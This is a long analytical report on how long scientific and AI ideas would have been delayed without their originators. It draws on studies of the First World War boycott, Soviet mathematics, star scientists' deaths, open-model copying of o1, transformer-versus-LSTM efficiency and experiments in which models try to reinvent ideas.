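Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses this collapse to study what scientists lose when they can't follow each other's work. The war split scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany, and the Allies continued to boycott Central scientists until 1926. Date stamps in Harvard's library show that a German journal of analytical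 chemistry took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s.

Iaria and colleagues collected the papers and references in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After war began in 1914, the share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent, relative to the share that went to recent work from the scientists' own country. Citations to the enemy camp's prewar papers did not fall disproportionately, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than unwilling to credit an enemy. The titles of papers from the two camps also became less similar, by half a standard deviation relative to titles from the same country. This gap widened each year until the war ended, then stopped widening but did not close.

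If most discoveries are about to happen anyway, the two camps should have kept making the same ones separately. Clancy takes the titles of their papers as a sign that they turned to different subjects instead. But a title shows a paper's subject, not its idea, so an American and a German could have published the same finding under different titles. A more direct test, which nobody seems to have done, would list one camp's findings from the war years and count how many the other camp made before the journals arrived.

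The losses in output are better evidence. Before the war, American biochemists relied heavily on leading research from the other camp, while American biologists relied on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30 per cent fewer papers relative to the biologists. Scientists who, like the biochemists, had relied on the other camp's research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and coined fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. If they could easily have found the missing German results themselves, their output should have fallen much less. The pattern held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, whom governments had put to work on weapons, and when they allowed for differences between camps and fields.

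The damage was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. This is some evidence against the view that important ideas are the safest because they attract the most rivals, but it doesn't refute it, because a two-year delay to an idea that many people build on does more harm than a twenty-year delay to a minor one. The journals eventually arrived, so we can learn from the war that waits of a year or two were common, but not how much longer they might have been.

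### Soviet and American mathematics

Soviet mathematicians were isolated for much longer. In 1936 the authorities attacked the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his main results for foreign journals, and from then on his colleagues published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian. Censors opened the letters they sent abroad. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares the fields in which Soviet and American mathematicians published between 1984 and 1989. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but the Soviets published 1.4 papers for every American one in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics.

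Borjas and Doran attribute these differences mainly to history. From the 1930s Andrey Kolmogorov built a school of probability theory and related subjects at Moscow State University, and American mathematicians did far less in those areas than expected for the size of their community. In the 1950s John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard developed the topology of manifolds, the study of curved spaces that look flat up close. Their students and collaborators produced a large body of work that Soviet mathematicians never replicated, because they lacked what Borjas and Doran call a "similar chance originator". So a country with thousands of capable mathematicians could lack a whole line of research for more than thirty years.

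Some of the gaps have other explanations. Soviet researchers lacked money for computers, and one American who knew them thought they avoided statistics because working with sensitive data was politically dangerous. If nobody could afford to work on a subject, or dared to, its absence is weak evidence that its ideas were hard to find.

In 1990 the mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Then he asked Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Diaconis said only that the two of them would now be able to solve it, so Reshetikhin had brought methods rather than a finished answer. Reporters repeat stories like this because they are striking, but it still shows that specialists in one country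 could lack useful methods for two decades while specialists in another had them.

Rediscovery across the divide could also be quick. In January 1962 NASA announced that its satellite Explorer XII had found a radiation belt with an unexpected boundary 40,000 miles from Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, about two years earlier. The gap may have been short because both countries had begun sending instruments into the same region of space. Mathematicians can choose among far more directions, so two isolated groups are less likely to choose the same one. English translations of the Soviet reports had appeared in 1960 and 1961, so the episode also shows that Americans sometimes missed Soviet work they could have read.

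After the Soviet Union collapsed, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Citations to Soviet papers from before the collapse also rose, to about 40 per cent above their earlier trend, so Americans found useful results they had overlooked. But total output hardly grew. About 336 Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, and Americans whose research overlapped with theirs published less and wrote fewer of the most highly cited papers. The newcomers' papers roughly made up the difference.

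Clancy finds this hard to reconcile with the low rates of scooping in academic research. If those rates were right and the isolation had been complete, most Soviet ideas would have been new to Americans, but he sees no clear sign that the ideas transformed American mathematics when they arrived. One possible reason is that university jobs and journal pages were limited, so the number of papers could not have grown much however good the new ideas were. The isolation was also only partial, since many Soviet journals had been available in translation since 1949.

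### Leading scientists who died

When a scientist dies, their published work remains available, but the work they would have done next is lost. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at 57 on average. They compared these scientists' co-authors with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who had lived. The quality-adjusted output of the bereaved co-authors fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed down.

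The fall was larger for co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's. It was no larger when the star had good connections to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost an "irreplaceable source of ideas" rather than a patron. But a loss of 5 to 8 per cent is modest, and the figure covers only people who had worked with the star. Other researchers might have supplied the missing ideas.

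In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) also looked at outsiders. They identified 3,076 small fields from the words and subject keywords in the last papers of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, about half of them after a long illness. They then compared these fields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientist had not died.

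| Papers written by | Share of the field's papers before the death | Change after the death |
|---|---|---|
| The star's former co-authors | 11% | down 20.7% |
| Everyone else | 89% | up 8.6% |
| All authors, leaving out the star's own papers | 100% | up 5.2%, which could be chance |

The co-authors had written only about a ninth of the papers, so their withdrawal reduced the field's output by about 2 per cent. By the fifth year, extra papers from people who had never worked with the star had fully made up for this drop. These newcomers came mostly from other fields, built on different earlier work, and were especially likely to write papers that became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They found little sign that the stars had used their influence over funding or journals to keep outsiders away.

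So the fields kept producing important work without the star, but the work was different. If a field's purpose is to make progress on a disease or a biological process, other people fulfilled it. The star's line of research shrank because the people best placed to continue it published less. Neither study can show whether anyone later made the discoveries the star would have made, since nobody knows what those were.

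Outsiders' reluctance to enter a dominant figure's subject can also make estimates of lag too long. A historian who judges a lag from how far rivals had got assumes they would have behaved the same way without the originator. If the originator was keeping people out, discovery would have been faster without them, and the true lag would be shorter than the estimate. This probably matters little for the transformer, because several companies were already competing openly in machine translation. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences that organise their work differently.

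### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. Users could already prompt models to write out their reasoning, but o1 had learned to do this through reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 12 per cent for its earlier model, GPT-4o.

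OpenAI said that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but it did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or how it calculated rewards. Its announcement included a few full examples of the model's reasoning, but users saw only a summary, partly, OpenAI said, to protect its competitive advantage. Rivals therefore knew roughly what kind of method it was and how well it worked.

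DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later and released R1 on 20 January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable open reasoning model. DeepSeek let anyone download the trained model and explained in a paper how it was trained, mainly with rewards that a program could compute. Such rewards alone were enough to make an experimental version, R1-Zero, write longer reasoning and go back over its mistakes. The paper also described what had failed, including a search procedure like those used by game-playing programs and a reward model that scored each step.

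In the same week Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a report on its model Kimi k1.5. Moonshot too had used reinforcement learning without search or scores for each step, and it claimed results equal to o1's. It explained its method but did not release the model.

The two companies reached nearly the same method in the same week, but both had o1 as a target, so their discoveries were at most independent of each other. We can't tell from their timing when either would have tried this without OpenAI. The timing does suggest that the method was fairly easy to find for a capable team that knew there was something to look for. Many outside researchers had guessed that o1 depended on an elaborate search, and the two companies found they could do without one.

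Full disclosure shortened the wait much further. Within days of the R1 paper, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, reported that he had reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle for less than $30. His model was small and the puzzle narrow, so this did not match R1, but he had copied the central idea within days of DeepSeek explaining it. That had taken about four months when OpenAI had only shown that the idea worked.

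### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured copying more broadly by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best models that companies keep on their own computers. In *Open-weight models*, it estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

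Individual delays can be much longer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before Meta's Llama-3-405B matched GPT-4 on one set of programming tasks. This may be partly because much of GPT-4's ability came from the size of its training run, which is expensive to match even for a company that knows exactly how.

The four-month gap doesn't show how much time AI would have lost without its leading companies, because their progress also helps the followers. A cyclist in another rider's slipstream can stay a few metres behind at a speed that would be too fast to hold alone, so the distance between them doesn't show how fast the second would go without the first.

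### Why copying times are not counterfactual lags

For a rival that catches up after an announcement, the relation is

counterfactual lag = copying time + time that the announcement saved

Suppose, for illustration, that DeepSeek would have spent another eight months on other approaches if it had never heard of o1. The counterfactual lag would then be a year, even though the copying time was still four months. If DeepSeek would have released R1 on the same day anyway, then o1 saved it no time, and the lag would be four months, the same as the copying time.

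Knowing that a result is possible usually saves time. Before o1, a laboratory with few chips had to decide whether to spend a large share of them on long training with problems whose answers could be checked. Afterwards it knew that the approach could work, so a disappointing first attempt was no longer a good reason to stop. Copying a result therefore usually takes less time than the field would have waited for it without the originator, and probably much less when the idea takes few resources to test but looks unpromising beforehand.

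Rivals could also catch up sooner by studying the leaders' outputs. They could measure how o1's scores rose with longer answers, read its published examples, and train their own models on text written by OpenAI's models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on such text. DeepSeek's researchers later wrote that they had not done so deliberately, but that their pretraining data from the web contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had hidden most of o1's reasoning, which limited what anyone could copy from that model. But an open model can still gain from older outputs, so Epoch's four-month figure probably understates how long the wait would have been without the leaders.

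Hiring also shortens copying times, as it did when OpenAI staff took their knowledge of RLHF to Anthropic. Hiring probably mattered less for R1, since by most accounts DeepSeek had recruited mainly within China. The size of this bias therefore varies between companies, and a historian needs to know who had worked where to correct for it.

Copying time can also be longer than the wait for someone else to publish the method. It usually ends when a rival releases a finished product, so it includes months of buying chips, training and testing that aren't part of finding the idea. A rival may also have the idea but be short of chips, or decide that paying for OpenAI's service is cheaper than building its own. For o1, copying seems to have saved more time than these delays added, because DeepSeek had a preview ready in ten weeks. Four months is therefore best read as a rough lower limit on the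 counterfactual lag for DeepSeek itself, though another laboratory might have been closer.

### Two proofs from the same model

In July 2026, two papers with the same solution to an open problem in quantum cryptography reached a preprint server three hours and 18 minutes apart, Peter Hall reports in Scientific American (*Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*). Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote one. Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Amit Sahai of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote the other. In their papers, all three credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a newly released OpenAI system, with the main ideas.

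The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which sends a message as a quantum state. The aim is that nobody who intercepts the state can split it between two people who can both read the message once they get the key. If the message is a single bit, a 0 or a 1, the two people can always win half the time by agreeing on a guess, so a good scheme keeps their chances close to half. In the new solution, the key picks one of three standard measurements, or none, for each of *n* quantum bits. The sender prepares the quantum bits so that the results of the measurements, each +1 or −1, multiply to +1 if the message is 0 and to −1 if it is 1. The chance that both people recover the message is at most

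½ + ½ × √(2ⁿ ÷ (4ⁿ − 1))

This is about 51.6 per cent with 10 quantum bits and 50.05 per cent with 20.

Ragavan and Sahai had heard the problem in the same talk at Berkeley earlier that month, but they used the model in different ways. Ragavan's *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (2026) describes a long conversation with a team of AI agents. The early rounds produced bounds that improved slowly, mostly by a complicated technique. He pushed the agents towards a simpler kind of proof, and they found a complete one in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai used a system built in Los Angeles that helps models pursue possible solutions and criticise them. Ragavan calls the resulting constructions and proofs "essentially identical", apart from presentation and one step. The two teams have since merged their work in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai,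 2026), which gives both versions of that step.

Neither team had seen the other's paper, so historians would usually call this an independent, multiple discovery. If either team had done something else that summer, the result would still have appeared on the same day. But both teams used the same model on the same question, and the model found the proof.

People who make the same discovery often share sources. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population, but Malthus had not worked out natural selection, and few people think that reading him disqualifies them as independent discoverers. The two cryptography teams chose the problem, steered the work and checked it, but the central idea came from one system that both were using. As evidence of how hard the idea was to find, their papers are closer to one researcher solving the problem twice than to two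 independent discoveries.

The teams' chances of success were also linked, because whatever in the model's training made the proof easy for one team to find made it easy for the other. Their agreement therefore suggests that the model could find this proof under different guidance, but it is poor evidence of how long people would have needed without the model. Nobody knows how many others gave the model the same problem and got nothing, and journalists tend to notice coincidences as close as three hours.

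Other work on the problem gives some evidence of how long the solution would have taken without the model. Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord introduced the modern framework for the problem in 2019, and Ragavan tried and failed to solve it a couple of years before he used the model. Earlier in 2026, Broadbent and several collaborators published nearly the same scheme with a much smaller set of keys. They conjectured that it had a weaker level of security and proved this only for up to three quantum bits. Ananth remembered having seen the scheme just before he posted his paper. "In hindsight, this was an obvious thing to look into," Broadbent told Hall.

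In *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption*, a third group, Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi (2026), studied a general family of schemes that includes this one. Ananth and colleagues describe that work as concurrent and independent, and Botteron had also worked on the earlier scheme, so the group came to the subject on its own. But Ananth and colleagues call the analysis complementary and do not present it as a second proof of the same result. Several people could therefore have designed the scheme, though the proof might have come months or years later.

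The function lag might have been shorter than that. After the first version of the merged paper appeared, Andrea Coladangelo, Qipeng Liu and a colleague named Xie proved that a more familiar kind of scheme could also be secure if the sender added a random mask. They may already have been working on it, or the merged paper's result may have encouraged them. We can't tell which from the dates alone.

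If either team had been missing, the proof would have been delayed by a few hours at most. Without the model, the delay could have been much longer, just as players could hardly have found step-by-step prompting before GPT-3 existed. Ananth told Hall he had been preparing himself for someone else to find the proof too, because "everybody has access to [the model]". Once a public model can solve a problem, the wait depends mostly on how soon someone thinks to ask, and here two people had heard the question in the same talk.

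## Experiments that replace an AI idea with its substitute

A long wait for an idea matters little if something already available does nearly the same job. Controlled comparisons measure how close the substitute comes. They are most useful for estimating a function lag if the substitute already existed when the idea appeared.

### LSTMs and transformers at equal compute

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI compared LSTMs and transformers that had the same number of parameters and were trained on the same text (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*). The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but they did worse on later words, as we would expect from their fixed-size memory.

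Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead compared how much computation LSTMs and transformers needed to reach the same prediction error. Their LSTMs followed the best practice of 2017, so the substitute existed when the transformer appeared. The models were small, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each design and used single-layer LSTMs, which had done better than two-layer ones at both the smallest and the largest sizes.

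The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77 times at the amount of computation that notable models used in 2017. The advantage grew because each doubling of computation cut the transformer's error, excluding the part that the researchers assume no model can remove, by about 6 per cent, and cut the LSTM's by less.

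They also undid four changes that developers had made to the transformer since 2017, and the older version improved with scale at almost the same rate. Most individual changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the efficiency gains that they could explain at 2023 levels of computation, measured on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, the field would have lost far more without the transformer than without any one of the later refinements.

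These results have two main weaknesses. The fitted trend starts at 10¹⁶ operations, and the 2023 figures extend it to more than a million times that number. Developers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, while hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap.

Other estimates of the gap are smaller. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 77 with a gain of 60 that they attribute to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). But a figure of 61 in that paper comes from an older comparison between the transformer and a 2014 translation network, on one test. That figure also includes three years of other improvements, such as the attention that Bahdanau and colleagues added to recurrent networks. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's own share of progress using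 a factor of about 7, which they equate with nearly two years of algorithmic improvements.

### From an efficiency factor to months

An efficiency factor becomes a delay if we know how fast developers' computing budgets grow. Suppose a substitute needs *f* times as much computation for the same result, and budgets multiply by *g* every year. Then

delay in years = ln f ÷ ln g

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 77-fold gap takes about 37 months to close (ln 77 ÷ ln 4.1 = 3.1 years). A developer using LSTMs, with a budget on that trend, would have been that far behind one using transformers. The delays in the table are this report's calculations, and they assume that nobody improves the LSTM and that budgets stay on trend.

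| Efficiency gap | Where it comes from | Delay at 4.1-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Upper end for most later refinements | 6 months |
| 7 | Ho and colleagues | 17 months |
| 29 | The lower error in Gundlach and colleagues' tests | 29 months |
| 77 | Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 scale | 37 months |
| 352 | Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 2023 scale | 50 months |

The delay depends heavily on how fast budgets grow. If they had only doubled each year, a 77-fold gap would have meant a delay of 6.3 years. Budgets might well have grown more slowly without the transformer, because investors were paying for results that transformers produced.

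A developer can also avoid the wait by spending more at once. OpenAI trained the first GPT for about a month on eight graphics processors in 2018. At a 77-fold gap in computation, an LSTM of the same quality would have needed about 600 processors for that month, which a large company could have afforded. However, an LSTM must read each passage in order, so 600 processors might not have finished in a month. Counting operations ignores this and so understates the LSTM's disadvantage. The delay is harder to avoid for the largest models, because their developers are already spending as much as they can.

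These figures help estimate the function lag for pretraining large models, which the dates alone put anywhere between zero and three years. The transformer's design lag was probably one to two years. If the gap was near 77, someone else would probably have published a transformer before LSTMs caught up, so the function lag for the largest models would have been about as long as the design lag. If the gap was nearer 7, LSTMs would have been about 17 months behind, and they could have caught up either before or after someone else published a transformer.

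### Recurrent networks that came later

Some newer recurrent designs do much better than the LSTM. Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba in December 2023. Like an LSTM, it keeps a running summary of the text, but its update rule is simple enough for a computer to process all positions in parallel. They reported that a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters beat transformers of its size and matched transformers twice as large. In May 2024, a group including Sepp Hochreiter, the LSTM's co-inventor, published xLSTM and reported results close to those of Mamba and the best transformers.

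In a larger controlled test in 2024, NVIDIA researchers trained Mamba models and a transformer, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Mamba matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse at copying from the text and reasoning over long passages. A hybrid in which 7 per cent of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. So by 2024 a substitute could do nearly everything a transformer could, and adding a few attention layers made up the difference.

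Neither Mamba nor xLSTM existed in 2017, and transformers influenced both. One kind of xLSTM layer uses the simplified attention that Schmidhuber described in 1991, and the xLSTM group explicitly set out to apply techniques from modern language models to LSTMs. Transformers influenced Mamba less, since its mathematics comes from control theory, but its developers knew which results they had to match and how to train on enormous amounts of text.

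Mamba came six and a half years after the transformer, but a field without transformers would probably have produced such a design sooner, because few people had a reason to improve recurrent networks once transformers outperformed them. In November 2016, seven months before the transformer paper, researchers at Salesforce published a quasi-recurrent network that did most of its computation in parallel and ran up to 16 times as fast as an LSTM. If translation teams had kept looking for faster models, some would probably have built on it.

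### Demonstrations in place of preferences

The obvious substitute for RLHF is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. It existed well before InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues compared several forms of it using the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71 per cent of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to versions fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two collections of language tasks from 2021, 78 and 79 per cent of the time. InstructGPT also beat a version trained only on demonstrations that OpenAI had collected for the purpose, but by a smaller margin.

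In that last comparison, InstructGPT started from the model trained on demonstrations and then learned from tens of thousands of further judgements. So the experiment doesn't show whether the same labour put into more demonstrations would have closed the gap.

More computation was a poor substitute for training on human feedback. Labellers preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that a summarization model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback beat a supervised model ten times its size. Extra size mainly makes a plain GPT-3 better at continuing text, so the formula for turning an efficiency factor into months doesn't apply.

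Fine-tuning on better demonstrations worked well. In May 2023 a group led by Meta published LIMA, a model of 65 billion parameters fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any preference training. On 300 test prompts, people judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 65 per cent of the time and those of GPT-4 43 per cent of the time. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, though users disagreed about how much that had improved it. LIMA's recipe would have been possible in 2022, but its base model was newer than GPT-3, and by 2023 its developers had seen what a good assistant's answers looked like. Still, a company without RLHF could probably have released a useful assistant at about the same date.

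Supervised training seems to prepare models less well for changed conditions than reinforcement learning does. A 2025 study by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on a card game and a navigation task and then changed the rules. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better under the new rules than those trained on worked demonstrations. Their rewards came from a program that checked the answers, though, so the result is only indirect evidence about training from people's preferences.

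### Answers without written reasoning or tools

The simplest substitute for chain-of-thought prompting is to have the model answer directly, which was possible from the start. In 2024 Zayne Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. In the papers, having models write out their steps raised scores by an average of about 14 points on symbolic puzzles, 12 on mathematics and 7 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, up to 95 per cent of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's answer.

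So for most uses outside mathematics and logic, prompts without written steps would have served almost as well. Written steps can even make answers worse. Another 2024 study tested models on tasks that people do worse on when they stop to think. OpenAI's o1-preview scored up to 36 points lower than GPT-4o, which answered directly, on a task that involved learning the hidden rules behind strings of letters.

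Sprague and colleagues also found that on symbolic problems, having the model write out its steps was less accurate than handing the calculation to a dedicated program. Luyu Gao and colleagues tested this cleanly in their PAL paper by applying every method to the same problems with the same model, OpenAI's Codex. They also made a harder version of the GSM8K word problems, using numbers of up to seven digits.

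| Method | Ordinary problems solved | Problems with large numbers solved |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Write out the steps | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Write a program and run it | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Written steps were nearly as good as the tool when the numbers were small, but solved less than half as many problems when the numbers were large. The value of a tool therefore depends on how often a task needs something the model does badly, such as exact arithmetic. Someone who tested only ordinary word problems might have concluded that tools hardly mattered.

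More capable models show a similar pattern. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved 88.9 per cent of that year's AIME competition problems without tools and 98.4 per cent when it could run Python. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Python and web browsing together raised o3's score from 20.3 to 24.9 per cent. Tools are indispensable when the answer isn't in the model's training data, such as today's share price.

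### Asking a model to reinvent an idea

The comparisons so far test how well a field could have managed without an idea, but a newer kind of experiment tests how easily someone could have found it. Researchers remove an idea from a language model, or train a model only on text written before the idea was published, and ask the model to solve the problem that the idea solved.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested whether three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters could reinvent 20 classic algorithms. They first used unlearning, a further round of training that rewarded a model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. They then gave the model programming problems that only a fast enough method could solve, with 128 attempts for each algorithm. Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the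 20. The nine they missed include Volker Strassen's surprising method for multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications than the standard method. Given a step-by-step description in words, two of the models recovered every algorithm at least once, so they could still write the code.

Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates as rough upper limits on what the models could invent, because unlearning leaves traces. The models still revealed something about Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes in 18 to 28 per cent of test questions. But unlearning can also damage a model. After Gemma unlearned a method used in file compression, its score on an unrelated mathematics test fell from 82.2 to 45.6, and that damage could partly explain why it failed to recover the method. A Qwen model lost only about two points on the same test and also failed, so damage can't be the whole explanation.

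The problems also contained substantial hints. One required the model to invent a shortest-path algorithm and stated how fast it had to be, which implied that such an algorithm existed. DeepSeek had the same advantage after o1, and it makes recovering an idea easier than discovering it.

The results only partly match the history of multiple discovery. Several mathematicians independently found the Bellman–Ford and Floyd–Warshall methods for finding shortest routes in the 1950s and early 1960s, and the models recovered both. But without a hint, the models never recovered the Knuth–Morris–Pratt method for searching text, although more than one person had found it by about 1970. Vojtěch Jarník published what we now call Prim's algorithm in 1930, and Robert Prim and Edsger Dijkstra each found it again in the late 1950s. Only one model recovered that algorithm without hints, in 3 per cent of its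 attempts. So an idea's difficulty for these models is a poor guide to how many people would have found it.

A model's failure may also reflect the limits of language models rather than the difficulty of the idea. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that they lack a way to form new explanatory hypotheses when data are scarce, using general relativity as his example. If so, a model could fail to reinvent an idea that physicists were close to finding. In *InquiTree* (2026), research agents did worse on papers published after their training data ended. But the cryptographic proof that two teams got from GPT-5.6 shows that much larger models can find some new results, so they may succeed where models with 4 to 12 billion parameters failed.

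Unlearning experiments also have to settle how much to remove. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a result together with all the knowledge that directly supports it, then asking the model to derive it again. This would be a strict test of invention, but it removes too much to estimate a counterfactual lag. The 2017 team's rivals had read Bahdanau and colleagues on attention, and Parikh and colleagues on doing without recurrence, so a model standing in for those rivals should retain the knowledge in both papers but nothing published later.

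Training on dated text comes closer to this. *SciTBERT* (2026) trained a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025 on papers, patents and web text that existed by the end of that year. The 2016 model's training text ends six months before the transformer paper appeared. These models fill in missing words and can't write a research proposal, but researchers could use the 2016 model to measure how surprising the transformer paper's abstract was given the literature up to then. A text generator with the same cutoff could go further. If it proposed a translator built on self-attention in 1 of 1,000 attempts with a 2014 cutoff and 50 of 1,000 with a 2016 cutoff, the idea had become much easier to find in between. Converting such rates into years would require calibration, for example on ideas that were independently rediscovered at a known date.

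Levine, Duvenaud and Radford are working towards such tests for older inventions. Their *Introducing talkie* (2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether it can arrive at later ideas, such as those in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Its abilities are still modest. When shown examples of Python code, similar models wrote a few correct programs, all of them single lines or small changes to the examples.

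Leaks of later knowledge are a serious problem for this method, since a single modern footnote could give the answer away. Talkie, for example, has information about the United Nations, which was founded in 1945. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text got in. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes rediscovery as a general test of whether AI can produce transformative science.

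Experiments on recent machine-learning papers avoid some of these problems, because researchers can use models trained before the papers appeared. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) took 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, had a model restate each paper's problem without its solution, and asked other models to solve it. The models proposed a workable solution (the same function) more than 70 per cent of the time, but the published method (the same design) less than 19 per cent of the time. This suggests that function lags for typical papers are much shorter than design lags.

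The 70 per cent figure is probably too high. Nobody built the solutions, and the automatic judge was one of the models that had written them. In a blind test on 2026 problems, experts who had a preference judged the models' solution a better answer to the problem than the published one 73.5 per cent of the time. But they too were judging descriptions, and an untested proposal can look more promising than a finished paper.

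Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, asked models for research proposals and scored each out of 100 for its resemblance to the closest paper from 2025. One model scored 63.0 when given the research question from a later paper and the earlier papers that had inspired that work, 62.6 with the question alone, and 51.3 with the papers alone. The question may have hinted at the answer, even though the researchers tried to remove such hints.

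Any rival could have read the inspiring papers. If people resemble these models, a field can have all the ingredients of an idea and still be some way from finding it until someone asks the right question. The ingredients of the transformer were public in 2017, and Uszkoreit's contribution was to ask whether translation could work without recurrence. An experiment that gives a model this question skips part of the Google team's work, so it makes the idea look easier to find than it was.

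## What participants and close observers estimated

Some people who worked on these ideas, or followed them closely, have guessed what would have changed without them. Most did so on LessWrong, where many readers worry that AI is advancing too fast. As a result, most of the estimates are of how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of an idea, a product or a company, not of how long an idea would have been delayed without its originator.

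A long delay in developing an idea can have little effect on when powerful AI arrives. If RLHF had come two years late and chatbots had been trained on demonstrations in the meantime, powerful AI might have been delayed by only a few days.

### Christiano's few days

In a footnote added long after he published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He called these figures wild guesses, but they are consistent with each other, since 0.3 percent of four years is just over four days.

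Part of Christiano's reasoning was that safety researchers were a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He also thought others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would have tried RLHF or something equally good.

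Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced. The dated record contains no clear example of such a team before 2023.

Christiano has written that, after talking to people at OpenAI before he started on RLHF, he thought it implausible that nobody would apply reinforcement learning to language models. But he also recalled that most researchers then considered training on human judgements impractical. Both can be true if the doubters would have changed their minds as models improved. The delay without him would then depend on how long that took, which he did not estimate.

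### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated that this led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of it to RLHF. Christiano called the figure "totally unreasonable", and Habryka then explained how he had reached it.

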